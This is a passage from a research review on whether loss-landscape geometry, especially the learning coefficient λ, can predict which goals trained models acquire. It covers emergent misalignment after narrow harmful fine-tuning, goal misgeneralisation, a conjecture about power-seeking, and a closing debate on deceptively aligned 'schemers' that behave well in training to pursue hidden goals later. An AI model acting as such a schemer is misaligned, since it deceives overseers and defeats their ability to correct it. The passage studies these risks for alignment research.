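These results explain why ordinary fine-tuning does not stay at the narrow solution, but they are weak evidence that degeneracy determines the outcome. The broad solution has a lower training loss, so the free energy formula favours it regardless of degeneracy once there are enough data. The comparison is also uneven, because the penalty kept the narrow model from reaching its lowest possible medical loss. Soligo and colleagues did not estimate λ for either solution.

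### Why the broad solution fits better

Surprisingly, a model that gives bad advice on everything fits medical data better than one that gives bad advice only on medicine. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model must also recognise which questions are medical, and that cross-entropy penalises rare mistakes heavily. Suppose the broad model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.11. If the narrow model does the same on 95 per cent of questions but misclassifies the rest and gives their answers a probability of 0.001, its average loss is 0.45. One reader objected that language models can easily recognise medical questions. Another replied that some cases are unclear, such as whether jaw pain is medical or dental, and that even slight doubt raises the loss. If the researcher's explanation is right, narrow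 models should be less confident in bad advice when a question is less clearly medical, but the post did not test this.

The account assumes that the model already has a single way of behaving badly across many domains. Soligo and colleagues leave open why it would. Commenters suggested that characters in pretraining text who do one kind of harm often do others, so a general notion of a bad character helps the model predict the text. Fine-tuning could then strengthen that notion without building anything new.

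In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found such a structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same answers with the speaker described as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its activations differed between the two descriptions. The directions of these differences overlapped across four unrelated fields by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

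However, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, so this intervention did not produce a narrow solution. Nadaf studied a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the structure need not come from pretraining.

He also tested whether the loss landscape is unusually flat in the directions linked to this structure, which would explain why fine-tuning moves along them so easily. Along each direction, he fitted a power law to the rise in a loss as the weights move away from their original values. The exponent is 2 in an ordinary valley and higher in a more degenerate one. It was 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random ones, and the method gave 4.00 on a test case with a known exponent of 4. The persona directions were stiffer than the random ones, with about seven times the total curvature.

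This does not necessarily contradict the finding that the broad solution is more stable, because the two studies measured different losses at different points. Nadaf measured around the original model, where high curvature in a direction means that a small weight change in that direction alters the outputs a great deal. Fine-tuning can therefore achieve a lot in such a direction with a small norm, which is what Soligo and colleagues mean by efficiency. They also found that the broad solution changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the narrow one did, even on medical questions. The broad solution may therefore be easy to reach because the model is sensitive in that direction, not because the landscape there is degenerate.

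### Explaining an outcome and predicting it

Soligo and colleagues compared two solutions they already had. To predict the outcome, someone would have had to think of both solutions and measure them before knowing which one ordinary fine-tuning finds. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a survey of experts, conducted before the original study came out, showed that the result was highly unexpected.

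Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other solutions without using a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules. None gave clearly better behaviour on general questions at an equal or lower training loss. This supports the view that ordinary training rarely finds the narrow solution, though only for one model and one dataset.

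A measurement that does not use the loss landscape has come closer to real prediction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the original model's activations on the fine-tuning data and on 822 test prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts whose activations had been closer to the training data's average tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how well the method predicts single answers, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest.

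They also dispute the idea of one general direction for misalignment, which Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In one model, the directions learned from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those learned from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as code instead of advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. A geometric account may therefore have to cover several broad solutions, depending on the data, instead of one.

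### How much the outcome varies by seed

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds for each. They scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings for alignment, on a scale from 0 to 10, and measured how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure version. The table lists the five models with a statistically significant drop on at least one seed. An asterisk marks each significant drop.

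| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The researchers class the last three models as inconsistent, but the score fell with both seeds in all three. The seed seems to have changed the strength of the effect. There is no sign of two distinct outcomes like those in the bracket task, though two seeds are too few to rule them out.

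Misalignment usually appeared late. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task. For Qwen3-235B, this checkpoint came after 24 of 40 steps with one seed and after 12 with the other. An early checkpoint may still contain a hidden broad solution, as the weakly penalised medical models did. Under adversarial prompts, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model, but that of DeepSeek-V3.1 did not.

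When fine-tuned on bad medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned early in training, so the data mattered more than the seed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise reports that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. It also reports that neither the size of the gradients nor the similarity between adapter weights during fine-tuning reliably signalled when behaviour would change.

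### Agreement between pretraining runs

Fine-tuning starts from a model produced by a single training run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied how much such runs differ. They trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The seed determined the starting weights and which examples went into each batch.

Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model in which the loss had suddenly spiked. Individual answers agreed less well. The researchers compared multiple-choice answers using Cohen's κ,

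κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement (κ) peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, then settled near 0.5. The peak probably occurred because all the models were giving the same wrong default answers. If there are four options and chance agreement is 25 per cent, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Small models often guess, so these disagreements need not come from different rules.

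The researchers also tried to predict a run's final accuracy from its weights. They sorted checkpoints into five states using statistics such as the size and spread of the weights, and counted how long each run spent in each state. For the largest model, these counts explained 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy, but there were only ten runs, and the two with loss spikes dominated the result. For the model with 160 million parameters, the counts explained 3 per cent. The predictions were reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation.

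### Measuring λ in models with billions of parameters

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared it with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. In theory, the number of bits needed per weight is about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of weights and ε the allowed rise in loss. A more degenerate solution should therefore tolerate coarser rounding. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels needed rose in a straight line with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Both quantities increase during training, so a close correlation is less striking than it looks. The researchers suggest that a measure of complexity could help predict out-of-distribution behaviour, but they did not test this.

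In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun compared such estimates with a known mechanism. They used Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 blocks of ordinary hidden units, for a total of 144 components. The task was to predict the right closing bracket in nested strings with several types of bracket. They first identified a circuit of 26 components by switching components off and altering their outputs. They then estimated λ for each component by moving only that component's weights.

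The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the trained solution. A pull strong enough to prevent this left an estimate that reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore kept only samples that barely changed the predictions. Within that region, the loss was almost perfectly bowl-shaped, and the estimate reduced to

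½ · Σᵢ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ),

where the μᵢ are the curvatures in different directions and s grows as the sampling becomes stricter. A direction with high curvature adds 1/2 and a flat one adds nothing. For curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the total is 0.75 when s is 100 and 1.25 when s is 10,000. The model's curvatures were similarly spread out, so the estimate kept rising with s and never settled on a single value of λ. It also contained almost nothing beyond ordinary curvature.

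At the end of training, switching off a component tended to have a larger effect if its estimate was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Changes in a component's total curvature during training also correlated with changes in the effect of switching it off (0.51), but mostly because both followed a trend shared by the whole model.

The estimates poorly tracked how the circuit's own components grew in importance. Ji and colleagues explain this with the example of an output sθ, where θ is a weight. The weight's λ is 1/2 whether s is large or tiny, but removing the weight changes the output far more when s is large.

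The study does not compare models that learned different rules or test whether λ predicts answers outside training. Researchers have learned more about behaviour from sampling when they recorded a behavioural quantity instead of λ. After Wang and colleagues reweighted the training data of a reward model, they noticed that it had become much worse at judging answers to safety-related questions that a model should answer. They used sampled weights to trace the decline mainly to a small class of training pairs, and confirmed this in an experiment that removed the influence of those pairs.

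## What geometry can and cannot say about a model's goals

To forecast a model's goal from the loss landscape, a researcher would need an argument of roughly this form:

1. We know which goals training could produce.
2. Those goals fit the training data equally well.
3. We can measure the complexity of the solutions that implement each goal.
4. SGD favours solutions with low complexity on that measure.

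If all of this holds, training should most often produce the goal with the least complex solutions, and the measurements should predict the share of runs that learn it. Each premise has failed in at least one experiment so far.

### Unlisted goals and unequal fits

Li and colleagues designed their bracket data around two rules, but 18 networks followed a third, unplanned rule. Goals can also form a continuum. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. A shield protected it from a collision but earned nothing by itself. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of each one, so it made sense to collect shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields. Its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields"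 and "prefer shields while monsters are about", so a calculation that compared only those two goals would have missed the one it learned.

The candidate goals for a deployed system depend on everything that stayed constant during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Booking restaurants and booking whatever the user preferred led to the same bookings then, and few people would have thought to list them as separate goals.

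Equal fit is a strict condition when the dataset is large. Suppose that on just ten of a million examples, a model with one goal has a loss one unit higher than a model with another. In the free energy formula, those ten examples multiply the odds against the first goal by about 22,000, as much as a difference of 0.7 in λ would. A few examples that separate two goals can therefore outweigh a modest difference in complexity. This is consistent with the large effect of a few misplaced coins in CoinRun. The broad and narrow solutions in fine-tuned language models did not fit equally well either.

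The posterior can still favor a simpler policy with higher regret if the difference in complexity is large enough. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes that theoretical safety guarantees, where they exist, assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy. Suppose "close enough" means a regret of at most 0.001 per episode. After a million episodes, the posterior can still prefer a policy that exceeds this limit if its λ is lower by more than about 72. The λ values of the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice differed by about 200.

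The paper applies the same reasoning to power-seeking. For an agent trained in many environments, a single policy of gathering resources first, whatever the task, might be simpler than a separate policy for each environment. The posterior could then favour resource-gathering even if it earned less reward. This is a conjecture, since nobody has measured λ for such a policy.

### The precision a forecast needs

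When two solutions have equal loss, the leading terms of the free energy formula give odds between them of n raised to the difference between their λ values.

| Difference in λ | Odds with a million examples | Odds with a trillion examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| 2 | 1 trillion to 1 | 10²⁴ to 1 |

With a million examples, a difference of 2 makes the outcome nearly certain. The difference must be below 0.16 for the less common solution to appear in at least 10 per cent of runs.

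Published estimates are far less precise than this. For the mouse agents, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from about 6 to 85, depending on the phase. If the seeds are independent, reducing the standard error of the mean to 0.1 would take about 3,200 seeds for the drifting phase and 730,000 for the cheese-seeking phase. Someone who had trained 3,200 agents could instead count how many pursued each goal, which would give the shares to within a percentage point or two.

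Some of this spread may reflect real differences between solutions, because networks with the same behaviour can have different λ. In that case the average λ is the wrong number, because a behaviour's posterior probability is the sum over all the regions that implement it. With a million examples, a region whose λ is lower by 1 contributes as much to that sum as a million otherwise similar regions. The simplest implementation, which has the lowest λ, therefore dominates, and training may not have found it. In the mouse experiment, λ was still falling long after the agents' behaviour had settled.

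If runs split 60 to 40 between two goals, then by the leading term alone, the two values of λ must agree to within 0.03. Symmetry can guarantee this. If red and green play the same role in the training images, swapping an agent's red and green input weights turns a solution that uses one colour channel into an equally good solution that uses the other, with exactly the same λ. The theory then correctly predicts an even split. For two unrelated goals, such close agreement would be a coincidence, though the terms that the formula omits could also produce the 60 to 40 split by cancelling a larger difference in λ.

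The other possibility is that the split comes from the starting weights and early noise, and the runs are not sampling the posterior. More data could help decide between these explanations. If the runs do sample the posterior, the losses stay equal and λ differs by 1, then ten times as much data should change the split from 60 to 40 to 15 to 1. An unchanged split would suggest that something other than λ was responsible, unless the extra data also changed the course of training.

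### What the number leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of λ would not identify a model's goal. The red-channel and green-channel agents have the same λ but choose different objects. To interpret λ, researchers must already know what the network does or how it works.

The solutions with the lowest λ might also have an algorithm that people can read. Levine posed this possibility as a mathematical problem about addition modulo an odd number p, using a network whose units square their inputs. Some exact solutions give each active unit a single frequency, much like the circuits researchers have found in trained networks. The problem is to determine whether, in a region around such a solution, every exact solution with the lowest λ has this form. It was open in September 2026. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden units.

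λ measured on the training data may also contain no information about how a network behaves on other inputs. Suppose that all training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that the idle second unit of the toy network switches on only above x = 2. Small changes to the unit's weights do not activate it on the training inputs, so the nearby loss landscape does not depend on its outgoing weight. Networks with different outgoing weights can therefore behave very differently above x = 2 and still have exactly the same λ.

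Researchers can estimate λ on other data, as long as the weights are also near a local minimum of the loss on those data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* uses this to compare agents trained with different placements of the cheese. But to estimate λ for deployment, researchers would need examples of the situations the model will meet, and they could simply run the model on those examples and watch what it does.

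The word "simple" also has no fixed meaning across networks. Weight decay favoured Equal-Count at some depths and Nested at another. The way a task is written as numbers can matter just as much, as a linear version of CoinRun shows. Let d be 1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and let k be a constant that the agent always receives as a second input. The agent moves right if

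w₁d + w₂k

is positive. In training, the coin is always on the right. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no decisions, then makes the weights grow in the direction (1, k), so the score becomes proportional to d + k². When the coin is on the left, this is k² − 1. With k = 0.5 the agent turns left towards the coin, and with k = 2 it runs right, away from it. The game, the training levels and the learning rule are the same in both cases.

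### Deceptive alignment and path dependence

Many AI safety researchers worry most about a goal that training behaviour could never reveal. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has a long-term goal other than the intended one, and behaves well in training because that helps it pursue this goal later. Shah and colleagues compare such a model with one that does the task as intended. By assumption, the two behave identically throughout training, so only chance and the inductive biases of training can determine which one appears.

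Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that deception is the default outcome. He assumed training environments so varied that a model can succeed only if it fully understands what its designers want, and compared three kinds of model that would do so:

- An internally aligned model has the designers' goal built into it.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims at whatever the designers want, and uses its knowledge of the world to work out what that is.
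- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal and plays along.

Hubinger did not know which inductive biases training has, so he made the argument twice, under different assumptions about them. If path dependence is high, similar runs can produce very different models, and what matters is how easily gradient descent can reach each kind. He cited the varied BERT copies as evidence of high path dependence. The model first learns rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as running right in CoinRun. To become internally aligned, it must perfect these stand-ins before it learns that it is in training, which Hubinger thinks unlikely because each improvement brings less benefit than the last. To become corrigibly aligned, it must learn exactly whose wishes count and in what sense, and every error lowers performance. To become deceptive, it needs only to change from caring about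 the stand-in now to caring about it indefinitely. A model that understands training would then work out that it should behave well. It would perform as well as its understanding allowed, so training would do little more to correct its goal.

If path dependence is low, all training runs converge on much the same solution, whatever happens early on. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view, citing grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence. He compared the three kinds of model by simplicity, meaning the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. All three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. An aligned model's goal takes longer to describe as the designers' wishes get more complicated, but a schemer can have any long-term goal, including one with a very short description. Schemers need extra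 computation to work out that they should act aligned, so a bias towards fast algorithms would count against them. Hubinger expected developers to avoid such a bias because it harms generalisation.

The two worlds are extremes, as he acknowledged, and the experiments on small networks fit neither. Changing the random seed can reverse an agent's preference between two objects, but better tuning can remove the effect of the starting weights on average accuracy. The account of high path dependence also depends on which changes gradient descent would make easily, but it includes no measurements of them.

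The argument from simplicity assumes, but does not establish, that code length predicts what SGD does. The philosopher Carlsmith says that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how SGD selects for it. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he adds that the benefits of a simpler goal seem quite small.

Hubinger stressed that the size of the bias matters. If it favours deception by 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, modest changes to training might be enough to overcome it. If it is 10,000 bits, developers might have to rethink training completely. He did not know which figure was closer. With a million examples and equal loss, these biases correspond to differences in λ of about 0.5 and 500. Current estimates cannot reliably detect a difference of 0.5, and a difference of 500 could be measured only by someone who already had both kinds of model.

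### What to count

Carlsmith thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument. An aligned model needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to find one. He prefers a looser version, in which we should take the possibility seriously because there are many ways for a model to become a schemer, though he admits this is "not especially principled".

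Belrose and Pope replied with a parody of the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). If a network is trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition, the number of functions that fit those problems perfectly exceeds 10 to the power of 430 million, and almost all of them give wrong answers to the remaining problems. By the same reasoning, networks should practically never learn to add, but they do. They generalise even though bad solutions are within reach. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data but did no better than chance on new data, and found them close in weight space to networks that generalised well.

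Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They also reject the idea that a model has a separate slot that could hold any goal. In their view, a goal is a way of describing behaviour, so it makes little sense to think of training as drawing goals from a list. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

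Hubinger answered that the parody counts functions when it should count weight settings. Simple functions correspond to many more weight settings than complicated ones, so a count of settings does not predict that networks will overfit. In the earlier example of a single unit, "always 0" was one of four functions that fitted the training data, but it accounted for 80 per cent of the settings that did.

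This answer keeps counting valid in principle, but it makes the argument for schemers much harder to complete. Nobody knows how many weight settings implement a schemer, or how to recognise one, and the number of goals a schemer could have is a poor substitute for that count. In later discussion of the essay, one critic asked what counting still adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. A defender replied that counting and weighting by simplicity are equivalent, because a simple specification leaves many details free, and each way of filling them in adds to the count.

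The parody is also limited, because a successful schemer would answer ordinary test questions correctly, just as all 270 bracket networks did whichever rule they followed. Good generalisation to familiar kinds of data therefore does not show that schemers are rare. The same critic pointed to CoinRun, where training with a few misplaced coins was enough for agents to learn the intended goal rather than some strange rule that also fitted those levels. The defender answered that CoinRun agents cannot scheme, and that a model that can scheme could behave perfectly in training with almost any goal. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a model will have long-term goals and be able to plan around its training, which counting possible goals cannot settle.

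*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which shows that "random" has no meaning until we specify the process. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord across the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle.

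A commenter objected that friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any reasonable choice of process. The post's author replied that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the less the count resembles real training. The counting argument seems to be a reason not to assume that a model is aligned, but we can't use it to estimate the probability that the model is a schemer.

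### Forecasting goals and steering them

Shah and colleagues point out that the idea of goal misgeneralisation does not itself predict which goal a model will learn. They suggest that a better understanding of inductive biases could make such predictions possible, and might eventually let developers change the biases to favour the intended goal. In the meantime, developers could train several networks and ask a person to decide whenever they disagree. This does not require ranking the goals, but it may be too cautious to be useful, and it fails if every network learns the same wrong goal.

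Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for studying how the structure of training data shapes the structure of the model. In their account, patterns in the data determine the geometry of the loss landscape, which guides the stages of learning and so determines the final algorithm. If researchers could partly reverse this chain, they could work out which data would produce the algorithm they want.

Steering a model this way requires a less precise estimate of λ than forecasting its goal does. With a million examples, raising the unwanted solution's λ by 1 shifts the odds against it by a factor of a million, so an error of a few tenths in the original estimate hardly matters. The almost-nested strings, which made all 100 bracket networks learn Equal-Count, are the best example so far. But researchers must still know which solutions are competing, and λ must change as they expect, which it did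 not for the almost-equal strings.

Forecasting remains unsolved even in very small cases. Levine writes that we currently observe which behaviour gradient descent selects outside training after the fact, instead of predicting it. In the full version of Levine's one-dimensional CoinRun problem, the coin's position is random in a share ε of training episodes. The task is to find a formula for the probability that a trained network moves right when the coin is on the left, in terms of ε, the network's width and how the game is encoded as numbers.

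In the linear example with the inputs d and k, the agent eventually learns to follow the coin if the share of left-hand coins is above zero, whatever the value of k. The standard approximations for infinitely wide networks give the same kind of answer, under certain assumptions about convergence. For networks of finite width, the problem was open in September 2026 for every value of ε, including zero.
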